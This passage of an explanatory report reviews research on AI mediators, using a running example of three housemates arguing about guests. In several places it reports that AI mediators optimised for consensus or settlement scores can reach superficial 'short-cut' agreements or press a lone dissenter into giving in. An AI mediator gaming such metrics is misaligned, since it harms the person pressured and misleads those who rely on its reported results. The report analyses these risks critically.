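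Another test suggests that some of the agreement is of this general kind. The researchers secretly left one or two people's opinions out of the model's input. Those people agreed less with the resulting statement, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The drop shows that the system responds to what individuals write, though Chloe might have liked its statement nearly as much if it had never read her opinion.

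In their essay, Tessler and colleagues concede that maximising endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland texts, but argue that common ground doesn't have to be a single shared view. A statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which gives later negotiations an agenda. Such a statement would be useful to the housemates, provided nobody mistakes it for a deal. Bakker and colleagues similarly warn that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous and use it to justify actions the minority never accepted.

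Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe points out that Habermas did not want people to organise discussion around reaching consensus, so a machine that optimises for it may undermine their freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that relying on technical fixes can take the politics out of political questions. In the shared house, Chloe may want Ana to admit to being inconsiderate, and a statement that everyone can sign would probably leave this out.

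The lack of direct contact is a more practical problem. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The essay accepts that private exchanges with a machine do little to build trust, empathy or reciprocity, which may matter more for resolving a conflict than for drafting a policy. If the three housemates never discuss the result, for example, they'll have a rule about guests but still won't be speaking to each other. Writing in private does reduce social pressure, and participants in the Habermas Machine experiments almost never reported feeling pushed towards a view.

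The system also relies on predicted consent, because the second model discards most of the candidate statements before participants vote. If it predicts Chloe's preferences wrongly, it may discard the wording she would have liked best. The essay proposes showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking follow-up questions when a prediction is uncertain. The 2024 experiments included neither safeguard. The essay also warns that predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, so the selection would reflect their preferences less reliably.

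Simulating the people as well can overstate how much they would agree. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language-model agents to replay 100 human groups' discussions of a logic puzzle. Each agent started from one participant's initial answer. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the real ones, by 34 percentage points with the model in chat mode and by 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the agents nearly always did, but the gap was almost the same when Shao compared groups with matching participation.

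A logic puzzle differs from a quarrel, and the Habermas Machine's predictions come from training on real people's choices. Still, if a mediator tests a settlement on simulated housemates, the real ones will probably agree less.

### Other ways to draft for a group

A group doesn't always need a single text. Generative social choice, a method that combines language models with voting theory, produces a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion. Suppose 100 tenants may send their landlord five statements. Any 20 tenants are then enough to deserve one, and the method guarantees that the list will represent them if their views are sufficiently similar. The Habermas Machine's voting rule doesn't guarantee minorities this representation.

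*Generative Social Choice* (2025) makes the method more practical. The user can limit the total length to, say, 100 words, and the algorithm decides how many statements to split them into. Language models make mistakes when predicting what people will like, so the new version allows for approximate answers and guarantees only approximately proportional representation. The researchers built it with GPT-4o.

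For three housemates, the guarantee is either trivial or weak. With three statements, each person is entitled to one, but with a single statement, only all three together are entitled to it, so Chloe has no protection on her own. The method is more useful at the start of a large dispute, when a mediator needs to show everyone what the main camps think, than at the end, when the group needs one rule.

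*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the writing of a single text. It treats each small piece of text as a decision, and uses a language model of each person to score how well the piece suits them. One approach tries to make the lowest individual score as high as possible. Another chooses among texts by lottery, designed so that no subgroup could use its share of influence to get a different lottery that all its members prefer. These guarantees hold for the preferences in the models, so they don't protect Chloe if her model is wrong. The lottery is also fair only before the draw, and the house would have to live with whichever text was drawn.

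In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025), each person has an ideal text and, in the simplest version, accepts a compromise if it is closer to that ideal than the status quo is. Each person begins as a coalition of one. At each step, a mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a text near the average of their two texts, giving more weight to the larger coalition. Those who accept form a new coalition, and the process stops when one coalition contains a majority.

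In the simulations, GPT-3.5 wrote both the ideal sentences and the compromises, all about global warming and at most 15 words long. When the mediator chose the best of ten suggested compromises, a majority formed after about five steps (4.8 with the best prompt). It took 7.5 steps when the model made only one suggestion and 41.8 when the mediator proposed random sentences. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the search is efficient but doesn't show whether people would accept its results.

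Comparing each proposal with the status quo is an advantage for mediation, and the Habermas Machine has no equivalent. But stopping at a majority loses much of that advantage. In Briman and colleagues' example, two of three agents unite around a text between their ideals, and the process ends without the third. Ana and Ben could leave Chloe out in the same way.

Distance between texts is also a doubtful measure of welfare, and Briman and colleagues accept that it may not reflect preferences in every field. Software that compares meanings would probably rate "guests may stay until ten" and "guests may stay until eleven" as almost identical, but Chloe could lose an hour's sleep under the second rule.

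### Evidence from 2026

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, to reduce the effort that mediation demands of them. It notes that a machine can summarise hundreds or thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using representatives might suit a city better than a shared house, and it increases the reliance on predicted consent, because a model also argues for the participants.

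*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested newer models as facilitators for groups deciding how to allocate money to charities. The groups' average consensus scores rose by 17 points with GPT-5 mini, 26 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28 with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second study that compared strategies, groups without a facilitation strategy gained 29 points, so the strategies can't explain most of the rise. Allocating money is a little closer to reaching a settlement than agreeing on a political statement is, because money for one charity is not available for another. But the participants were dividing the money among charities, not among themselves.

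People may also be unwilling to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen what such a system could produce, so experience might change their minds. The essay on the Habermas Machine leaves open whether people would participate in good faith when the political stakes were real.

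### When the text costs somebody something

If the housemates gave the Habermas Machine their four proposals as candidates, it would choose A (guests every night), because Ana and Ben outvote Chloe. Adding "no deal" to the ballot wouldn't change this. Before counting votes on a settlement, the mediator must therefore remove any proposal that someone likes less than no deal.

The prediction model must also predict something different. It learned from people's ratings of how much they agreed with a statement, but a mediator needs to know whether Chloe would sign a proposal and keep to it, or would rather carry on as before. A model can't learn this from the ratings of people with nothing at stake, so its developers would need data from real disputes and consent to use them.

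The mediator should also settle the terms before it refines the wording. If the 16 candidates contain slightly different terms, the housemates may choose one for its wording even though it gives Ana an extra night. It is safer to agree on C (guests until 10 pm on three nights) first, then have every candidate state the same hours and nights and vary only the explanation. The housemates can then choose the wording they like best without changing what they agreed to.

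Vague wording makes a settlement harder to keep, even though it makes a political statement easier to endorse. Three housemates might all sign "We will be considerate in the evenings" and then quarrel again on Saturday over what it means. Before anyone signs, the mediator could privately ask each housemate the same practical question, such as whether a friend who arrives at nine may stay until half past ten if everyone talks quietly. If their answers differ, the agreement needs clearer wording.

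Critiques become less reliable when people can gain by objecting. The revised statements in the experiments gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, which was harmless because nobody stood to gain. If Ana and Ben notice that complaints change the text, they will complain too. The mediator should therefore ask what each objection would change in practice. Revisions can also reveal who objected, which is a greater risk among three housemates than among five strangers.

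In the experiments, converging views counted as progress. That makes sense for an opinion about the voting age, but Chloe could come to agree that a home should be open to friends and still lie awake until midnight. If she suddenly endorses A, the mediator should ask what has changed before it treats her new view as consent.

Finally, each housemate has to accept the finished text, regardless of what the model predicted or how the vote went. The text should state plainly what each person gives up and gets in return. A housemate might sign more readily if the draft left out her loss, but she would discover the loss the first time Ana's friends stayed late.

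## Deciding when to speak and what to say during a dispute

Suppose the housemates argue about guests in a group chat that the mediator is reading. Ana writes that people came over only twice last week. Chloe replies that it was four times, once on the night before an exam. Ben asks whether they really have to do this again. After each message, the mediator has to decide whether to post something, and a sentence that would help now could do harm if posted five messages later.

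### The loop and the moves

A live mediator reads each new message, updates its estimate of where the dispute stands, and decides whether to speak. If it speaks, it chooses a move and words it. It then uses the replies as evidence of whether the move worked when it next updates its estimate.

The estimate covers what each person currently accepts on each topic, how angry they are, and who has gone quiet. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a "socially intelligent" mediator that looks for four kinds of problem. People may see the facts differently, be too angry or distrustful to listen, reason badly (for example, by fixing on the first number anyone mentions), or talk past each other. The mediator rates how urgently it should step in, and speaks only if the rating passes a threshold. It then scores three strategies on how well each would deal with the problem, and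 writes a message based on the highest-scoring one.

In the shared house, the usual moves might look like this:

| Move | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | People keep repeating themselves | "You all accept guests at weekends. Weeknights are still open." |
| Reframe | Someone is assigning blame | "Ana wants to feel at home here, and so does Chloe." |
| Calm | Messages are turning into insults | "Shall we stop for ten minutes and come back to Thursday?" |
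| Probe an interest | Someone makes a demand without a reason | "Chloe, what happens on nights when people stay past ten?" |
| Propose a trade | The interests are fairly clear | "Would three nights a week work if everyone left by ten?" |

A good intervention can fail if the mediator makes it at the wrong time. If the mediator proposes the trade before anyone has asked Chloe why she objects, the trade may solve the wrong problem, and she may conclude that the mediator only wants the argument to end. If it waits until Ben has called her impossible to live with, she may reject the same proposal because of the insult. If it comments on every message, the housemates may start arguing with the mediator instead of each other, or it may interrupt as Ana is about to apologise.

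### Recognising trouble and choosing the moment

Language models can be poor at choosing when to intervene in a dispute. In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models simulated ten-turn conversations in which speakers from different cultures come into conflict, and asked each model to name the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct answer was always one of six turns, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The models were right 11% to 36% of the time, and asking them to reason step by step didn't help. They apparently relied more on a turn's position in the conversation than on what the speakers had written.

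These were older models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three open models got more than 91% right after further training on the same kind of conversation. However, the "correct" turn was the one where the researchers had instructed a simulated speaker to start the conflict, so the trained models may have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. Real disputes have no such predefined turn, and there may be several good moments to speak or none.

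Recognising that a dispute is going badly seems to be easier. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues used recorded arguments between people playing the buyer and seller of the basketball jersey. After each exchange, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how badly the dispute needed a mediator, without being shown how it ended. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in an impasse and 3.2 in those that were settled. They were also higher when the participants later reported more frustration. But in the failing disputes the ratings rose as the argument went on, so some of the difference comes from late exchanges, when a warning is less useful.

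The researchers also asked 106 people to compare the model's interventions with those of novice human mediators, without knowing which was which. Seventy-one preferred the model's interventions and 35 preferred the mediators'. The group also rated the model's timing slightly higher (7.7 against 7.0 out of 10). However, they were reading other people's disputes, and an intervention that seems wise to a reader could still annoy the person it addresses.

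In a second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes. The parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the novice spoke and 77% of those in which the novice stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators thought more highly of their own performance than the buyers and sellers did. Hale and colleagues then worked out when GPT-4o would have intervened in each dispute. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

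This is weaker evidence for the model's judgement than it appears. In a friendly dispute, neither the novice nor the model has much reason to speak, so their timing will match and the parties will probably settle anyway. This problem is partly avoided by a further result, which is that among novices who did intervene, those whose reasons for speaking more often matched the model's also had fewer impasses. But the model never spoke to the parties in these two studies, unlike the mediator in Hale and Gratch's experiment with human sellers.

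### Negotiations with simulated parties

Testing a mediator on hundreds of real disputes would be slow and expensive, so most researchers have language models play the parties. ProMediate has Claude Sonnet 4 play the parties in six negotiations from Harvard teaching materials, including one between a drug company and a health insurer over the price of a new medicine. Each negotiation has several parties and topics, and each party starts with its own ranking of the options.

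GPT-4.1 read each message, inferred the speaker's attitude to the topics mentioned, and rated how far each pair of parties agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating averaged five things: shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, acceptance of the terms, a cooperative tone, and similar ways of deciding. The main measure, consensus change, is the average rating over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

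Liu and colleagues compared their socially intelligent mediator with no mediator and with a generic one that had only two simple prompts, about when and how to intervene. The table shows the change in consensus in percentage points. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic | Socially intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
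| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| No set behaviour | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing (the "hard" setting) | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

The paper emphasises the last row, where the socially intelligent mediator beat the generic one by 3.6 points. It made no difference when the parties had no set behaviour. When they avoided difficult topics, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Perhaps parties who were settling the easy topics first didn't benefit from a mediator drawing attention to the difficult ones.

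In the hard setting, the socially intelligent mediator also responded about four times as fast when consensus dropped (3.71 against 15.98). The paper defines this delay in turns but reports it in seconds, so the unit is unclear. However, agreement on the topic improved less in the five turns after its interventions than after the generic mediator's, so the gain in the hard setting may come from speaking more often. The main results have no margins of error, and GPT-4.1 both played the mediators and judged them, which could favour messages that match the model's own concept of agreement.

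### A harder test with hidden preferences

The benchmark *SoCRATES* (June 2026) covers a wider range of disputes. Yun, Park and colleagues had language models search the web for real conflicts and rewrite them as scenarios with invented names. The scenarios cover eight fields: sales, healthcare, the environment, deals between businesses, public policy, international relations, law, and conflicts inside organisations. The researchers collected five scenarios for each field, keeping only those that the simulated parties failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator.

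They then changed one thing at a time. They made the parties competitive, avoidant or accommodating, added a third party, made the history of the dispute five times longer, made the parties calmer or more easily provoked, or gave them different cultural backgrounds. Including the original, each scenario had 15 versions. The mediator saw the background, the topics and the conversation, but had to infer what each party privately wanted from their messages.

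The main score, consensus gain, compares the final level of agreement with and without the mediator:

100 × (S_with − S_without) / (1 − S_without).

If the parties reach 0.4 by themselves and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap and scores 33. Two other scores measure timeliness, meaning how soon the mediator speaks after a drop in agreement, and effectiveness, meaning how much of the gap closes in the five turns after it speaks. These are the results for five of the eight models:

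| Mediator | Share of turns followed by an intervention | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke most often and had the best timeliness but the lowest gains. Timeliness is easy to inflate, because a mediator that posted after every message would always respond to a drop at once. But speaking rarely isn't enough either, since Nemotron spoke least and did little better.

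The best time to intervene also depended on the dispute. When the parties were competitive or easily provoked, interventions worked best early, before positions hardened. In disputes with three parties or a long history, interventions worked better later, when there was more to summarise. The housemates' dispute involves three people, some of them quick-tempered, so their mediator might need to calm them early and save its summary for later.

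The best of the eight mediators, GPT-5.4-mini, closed only about a third of the gap. The two commercial models in the test were small, cheap versions, and larger models might do better. Gains averaged 41 in sales disputes but only 17 in conflicts inside organisations, which are probably closer to the housemates' because the people have to go on living or working together. On the unchanged scenarios, four of the mediators closed roughly half the gap, while competitive parties reduced the gain by 19 to 64 points, depending on the mediator.

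The automatic judge reads the whole conversation once for each topic and changes that topic's score only at turns that deal with it. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with those of human experts, compared with 0.37 for ProMediate's method, which scores every topic at every turn. The experts were two graduate students, trained and supervised by a researcher with a background in negotiation and diplomacy. Their ratings are good evidence that the judge can measure how far people agree, but they don't show whether the agreement is a good one.

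### What a consensus score leaves out

Suppose Ana and Ben begin the group chat in full agreement on proposal A (guests every night), while Chloe's agreement with each of them is only 0.1. ProMediate's method averages agreement across the three pairs, so the group scores (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4. The mediator points out that two people already agree and asks Chloe whether she could be flexible. She politely gives in, which raises the score for every pair, and so for the group, to 1. SoCRATES would record a consensus gain of 100 because no disagreement is left, even though Chloe's welfare has fallen from 40 to 20.

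The score would also be 1 if all three accepted C (guests until 10 pm on three nights), which leaves Chloe at 50. But the mediator would have to persuade all three to accept C, and only Chloe to accept A. Training a system to raise consensus quickly could therefore teach it to press whoever disagrees with everyone else.

Consensus scores can also penalise useful questions. If the mediator asks Chloe what she really thinks of A and she admits that she dreads it, measured agreement drops. In ProMediate, agreement often fell just after interventions the judge had rated highly, and its ratings had practically no correlation with the subsequent change in agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that parties sometimes reject good advice, and that good mediation sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open. Both explanations are plausible, but the judge's ratings may also be a poor guide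 to what helps.

Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't score satisfaction, fairness, trust or emotional repair, which they consider harder to measure reliably. With little extra work, though, they could add a useful check by estimating how many parties ended up worse off than if talks had failed. The researchers can see each simulated party's fallback, starting position on every topic, and weights for how much each topic matters, all of which are hidden from the mediator. A mediator that talked Chloe into A would fail this check despite its perfect consensus score.

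### Training a mediator to choose its moves

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, trained a model specifically to choose a mediator's moves. They used language models to turn 972 real cases from Chinese books on mediation into structured conversations. The cases include disputes between neighbours, between relatives, and between workers and employers. Each of the mediator's messages has one of 11 labels, such as understanding the situation, combining law with morality, or asking someone to see the other side's perspective.

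In their mediator, ProMediAgent, a small planner picks the label and a language model writes a message to fit it. The planner first learned to imitate the choices in the cases, then trained on simulated disputes, where another model rewarded it for progress towards a settlement. ProMediAgent settled 91% of test cases with simulated parties within 20 turns. The rate was 68% when the researchers replaced the planner's choices with random ones and kept the same language model, so choosing the right label evidently matters, at least with these parties.

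The 91% is a less reliable measure of good mediation, because a model also judged whether each case was settled, and the planner had practised on rewards of that kind. Wei and colleagues describe "short-cut resolution", in which a mediator gets a superficial agreement and ends the conversation before dealing with everyone's claims, a risk that a contingent fee also creates. To detect short-cut resolution, they also track how far each party moves through four stages of willingness to resolve the dispute. ProMediAgent did well on this measure, but an ordinary Qwen model with a more elaborate prompting method moved the parties further while settling only 77% of its cases. The measure should detect a mediator that ignores a party's claim, but it might not detect one that persuades Chloe to accept A willingly.

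The labels also reflect a directive style of mediation, and some would cause problems in other settings. One involves getting other people to help, such as a party's close friend. If the housemates' mediator asked Chloe's best friend to change her mind, it would spread a private quarrel and put pressure on Chloe.

A mediator needs a narrower set of moves in online flame wars (long exchanges of personal attacks) because there is often nothing to settle. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, collected 737 hostile threads from the discussion site Reddit. They split the mediator's work into judging (identifying unfair claims and the points where tempers rose) and steering (writing a message to calm people down). Models that did well at one task usually did well at the other.

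The researchers then had a small language model simulate how the users would reply. After the mediator's message, the replies contained fewer hostile words and exclamation marks but were almost as argumentative as before. That may be enough for a flame war, but in the shared house Ana and Chloe would still be arguing about the same four nights, though more politely.

The models' messages were also longer and much harder to read than interventions written by people. The human interventions asked more questions and addressed users as "you" more often. They came from a different collection of threads, so some of the difference may be due to the topics discussed. Still, someone in the middle of an argument is unlikely to read three careful paragraphs, so a designer could reasonably limit the mediator to two sentences.

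### Whether simulated parties behave like people

All these benchmark results depend on simulated people reacting to a mediator roughly as real people would. Human raters gave ProMediate's conversations 4.35 out of 5 for naturalness, but a conversation can sound natural and still develop in a way that no real one would. In a check of SoCRATES, people compared pairs of conversations and could tell 87% of the time which party was supposed to be more easily provoked. This shows only that the researchers can make a simulated party noticeably easier to provoke.

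*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people more directly, by giving the models the same personality profiles as people who had taken part in recorded disputes. It looked at language, how anger rose and fell, and bargaining strategy. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in language and emotion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in strategy. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026), notes that researchers have not rigorously established how faithfully models reproduce human behaviour in emotionally charged situations.

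Comparing simulated disputes with and without a mediator removes some of the error, because the same artificial parties appear in both, but it doesn't correct for the error that arises if those parties respond to mediators more readily than real people do. A language model reads every message and tends to take a reasonable suggestion seriously, whereas some of the "seniors" in the Korean experiment on dissent ignored the AI. Simulated parties also have no history with each other beyond what the prompt describes. The benchmarks are therefore more useful for finding a mediator's weaknesses than for predicting how many real disputes it would settle.

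### Learning from real groups

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) consider simulated groups too unlike real ones to learn from, so they began with 144 groups of three people. Each group did three tasks in a text chat: discussing a political question, dividing real money under rules that gave members unequal power, and agreeing on a charity to receive a donation. An AI facilitator took part, following separate instructions that the researchers had written for each task.

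The new system, GUIDE, then wrote one set of rules for all three tasks. One language model drew lessons from the conversations and the participants' ratings, and another turned the lessons into rules. At sampled moments in other conversations, a third model compared what the facilitator would do under the new rules and under the previous version. It could not see how the group would have reacted, but its choices agreed fairly well with those of human raters. The system kept rules that helped and dropped those that repeatedly did harm or went unused, ending with 53.

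Many of the most successful rules are about when to stay silent. The facilitator should stay out of rapid exchanges, wait when one person has asked another a question, and wait longer after a controversial claim. It shouldn't reopen points the group has settled. When it speaks, it should usually ask one person one question, and it should invite quiet members to contribute.

The researchers tried these rules on 154 new groups:

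| | Task-specific instructions | Learned rules | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.31 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 | < 0.001 |
| Comfort in speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% | 0.27 |
| Groups that divided the money validly | 84.6% | 76.8% | 0.11 |

People reported less friction even though the facilitator said less, and members of the same group rated it more similarly. The similarity matters because an average could hide the bad experience of someone like Chloe. Participants whose facilitator had the earlier instructions complained that it was pushy and misjudged the group's mood.

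Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned rules preserved task results. The differences in the last two rows aren't statistically significant, but both are declines, and by a rough calculation the true change in the money task could be anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 1. The groups also came from two separate studies, people weren't randomly assigned between them, and those in the second expected less of an AI facilitator from the start. The lower friction is encouraging, but a facilitator that stays quiet may leave some groups without the prompting they need to finish.

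The housemates' mediator could adopt most of these rules unchanged. However, the learned rules sometimes led the facilitator to accept a quick consensus that the judge would have questioned, and the mediator would need to correct this. Accepting a quick consensus does little harm when strangers are choosing a charity, but in the shared house it may only mean that Chloe has given in.

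## Measuring whether the mediation helped

To find out whether the mediator helped, someone has to measure how things turned out for each housemate and compare that with what would have happened without the mediator. The signed agreement isn't enough, because three months later Chloe may be sleeping well, or she may be spending half the week at a friend's flat and saying nothing about it.

### What researchers measure

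| Measure | Where it comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse rate | A count of disputes that end without a deal | Some deals leave a party worse off than no deal |
| Each party's points | The party's own weights for the issues, applied to the final terms | People misjudge what matters to them, or change their minds |
| Joint points | The sum of the parties' points | One party may lose while the total rises |
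| Emotion | Raters or software score the messages | People can write politely while they are furious |
| Perceived fairness | A questionnaire after the session | People may not know what else they could have had |
| Whether the settlement lasts | Interviews or records months later | People may keep to a bad deal because they are afraid or have nowhere to go |

The settlement rate is the easiest of these figures to collect but is hard to interpret. In the human-run mediation programme of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 68% of completed cases settled in 2024 (50 of 73) and 52% in 2025 (37 of 71). The mediators may have done worse, or judges may have sent them harder cases, since referrals of civil cases rose from 63 to 102. The court also considers how often judges refer cases and how satisfied the participants are.

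Researchers often measure perceived fairness with the Subjective Value Inventory. Its questions cover the outcome (did I get a good deal?), the process (was it fair?), the self (did I lose face?) and the relationship (would I work with this person again?). *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such feelings predicted people's later decisions in negotiations better than the economic result did. This makes the questionnaire especially useful when the people in a dispute will have to deal with each other again.

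### Scoring the jersey dispute

KODIS is a collection of simulated disputes, and it is the source of the quarrel over the basketball jersey. Its 4,061 participants came from more than 75 countries. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew, and each side read a different version of events, so that they would argue about the facts. Before they started, each person divided 100 points among four issues. A person's score for a deal is

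w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃ + w₄ℓ₄,

where w is the number of points the person gave an issue, and ℓ runs from 0 (they got nothing they wanted on it) to 1 (they got everything). A partial refund counts as 0.5.

These are the weights from Hale and Gratch's later experiment with an AI mediator. The last column is the product of the two weights, used in a calculation below.

| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Product |
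|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 38.9 | 2,217.3 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30.3 | 424.2 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15.7 | 251.2 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15.1 | 196.3 |

Suppose the buyer and seller agree on a partial refund, delete both reviews and apologise to each other. The buyer scores 57.5 and the average seller 64.9, for a joint total of 122.4. With a full refund instead, the total rises to 131.4, but the buyer gains 28.5 points and the seller loses 19.5, ending at 45.4. This would look like an improvement in a study that published only joint points. Researchers should therefore publish each party's score next to that party's no-deal outcome, and report how many people scored below theirs.

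The value assigned to an impasse also affects the results. Participants in KODIS could earn a bonus of up to $3 in proportion to their score, or a fixed $0.70 if the dispute ended in an impasse, so an impasse paid as much as a deal worth about 23 points. Hale and Gratch paid no bonus for an impasse and scored it as zero. A buyer who gets only the right to keep a bad review online scores 14 points, which counts as a gain over no deal in their experiment but would have been a loss in KODIS.

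### How much the two sides could trade

Both research teams measure the room for joint gains with a figure called integrative potential. It is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights:

IP = 1 − (sum of the products) / (length of the buyer's list × length of the seller's list).

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Two people with identical priorities score 0, and two people who care about entirely different issues score 1.

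The products in the table add up to 3,089. The buyer's list has a length of √(57² + 14² + 16² + 13²), or about 62.2, and the seller's has a length of about 53.9. Multiplying the lengths gives about 3,353, and 3,089 / 3,353 is 0.92, so the integrative potential is about 0.08.

On this measure the buyer and the average seller have little to trade, because both care most about the refund, which contributes more than 70% of the sum of products. The most promising trade is a refund for removing the buyer's review, because the buyer gave the refund more points than the seller did, and the seller gave the review about twice as many as the buyer did. But individual sellers varied a good deal. A seller who gave 20 points to the refund, 50 to the buyer's review and 15 to each of the other issues would have an integrative potential of about 0.37 with the same buyer. A mediator who is good at finding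 trades could help that seller much more than the average seller.

The formula treats similar weights as a sign of conflict, which is wrong for apologies. Each side's points are for *receiving* an apology, so both sides can get full points by apologising to each other. Yet two people who cared about nothing else would have an integrative potential of 0. A better measure for the housemates would use the actual proposals to calculate how much each person could gain without making anyone else worse off.

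### The experiment with an AI mediator

Hale and Gratch divided 164 human sellers among three conditions: an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator. GPT-4o always played the buyer. The 50 human mediators were novices from an online recruitment platform and had nearly the same instructions as the AI.

The AI mediator used two models. After each message from the buyer or seller, the small, quick GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The human mediators could also step in after any message, and every mediator could look up both sides' weights. Once the buyer and seller had exchanged eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away.

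| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Impasses | 26 (47.3%) | 29 (58.0%) | 32 (54.2%) |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | none |

The impasse rate was lowest with the AI mediator, but differences this large would often arise by chance (χ² = 1.26, p = 0.53). By a rough calculation, compared with no mediator, the AI mediator's true effect on the impasse rate could range from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 11. The experiment was too small to show whether the AI mediator reduced impasses. If the real difference were the 7 points in the table, researchers would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

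#### Emotion

GPT-4.1 scored each of the seller's messages on six emotions and a neutral category, with the scores adding up to 1. The researchers compared the messages just before and just after each intervention. In the disputes without a mediator, GPT-5 mini marked the points where it would have stepped in. These points are a sensible control, because a mediator tends to speak when tempers are high, and tempers may cool by themselves.

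The share of negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness together) fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages (t = 3.20, p < 0.01). It did not change significantly in the other two conditions, and the change differed significantly among the three (F = 4.57, p = 0.01). Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but there is no good evidence that it rose more than in the other conditions (p = 0.11 on the same test).

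Hale and Gratch conclude that the AI was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion. Their tests support a slightly weaker claim, because the significant test covers all three conditions together and the follow-up tests compare negative emotion before and after within each condition. Comparing the AI's effect directly with the human mediators' effect would have been more convincing.

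The emotion scores are also unreliable. When 255 people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58 for anger and 0.44 for compassion, but only at 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Sadness and fear are two of the three parts of "negative emotion", so most of that measure's parts barely correlated with human ratings. For anger alone, the difference among the conditions had a p-value of 0.07.

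Emotion scores may be even less useful across cultures. In KODIS, Hale and colleagues used GPT-4o's emotion labels to predict how people felt about the result of their dispute. A formula fitted to American pairs explained about 24% of the variation among other American pairs, but only 5% among South African ones. The labels may be less accurate for South Africans, or anger may mean something different in their disputes. Either way, a mediator that seems to calm people in one country might not do so in another.

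#### Joint gains and trade-offs

Hale and Gratch next tested whether the AI mediator's advantage over the human mediators grew with integrative potential. A positive β in the table means the advantage grew.

| Score | β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Joint points | 0.37 | 0.056 |
| Seller's points | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Buyer's points | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The result for joint points just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers call it marginally significant. The separate figures for buyer and seller give no sign that the buyer gained at the seller's expense. However, impasses count as zero points and made up more than half of the disputes in this analysis, so a higher score can mean better deals or more of them. The analysis also leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that people got better deals with the AI than they would have reached alone. The novices may also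 have been easy to outperform, since their disputes had the highest impasse rate.

The clearest result is that the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, while the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs (t = 8.00, p < 0.001). The humans' suggestions were also sometimes vague, such as a reminder that both sides would have to compromise. It is plausible that concrete suggestions led to better deals, but Hale and Gratch say further studies are needed to confirm this.

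#### How far the results apply

A mediator that can see how much weight each side gives each issue can find a good trade with little more than arithmetic. In the shared house, the mediator would first have to infer those weights, and the accuracy of its guesses would limit the quality of its suggestions.

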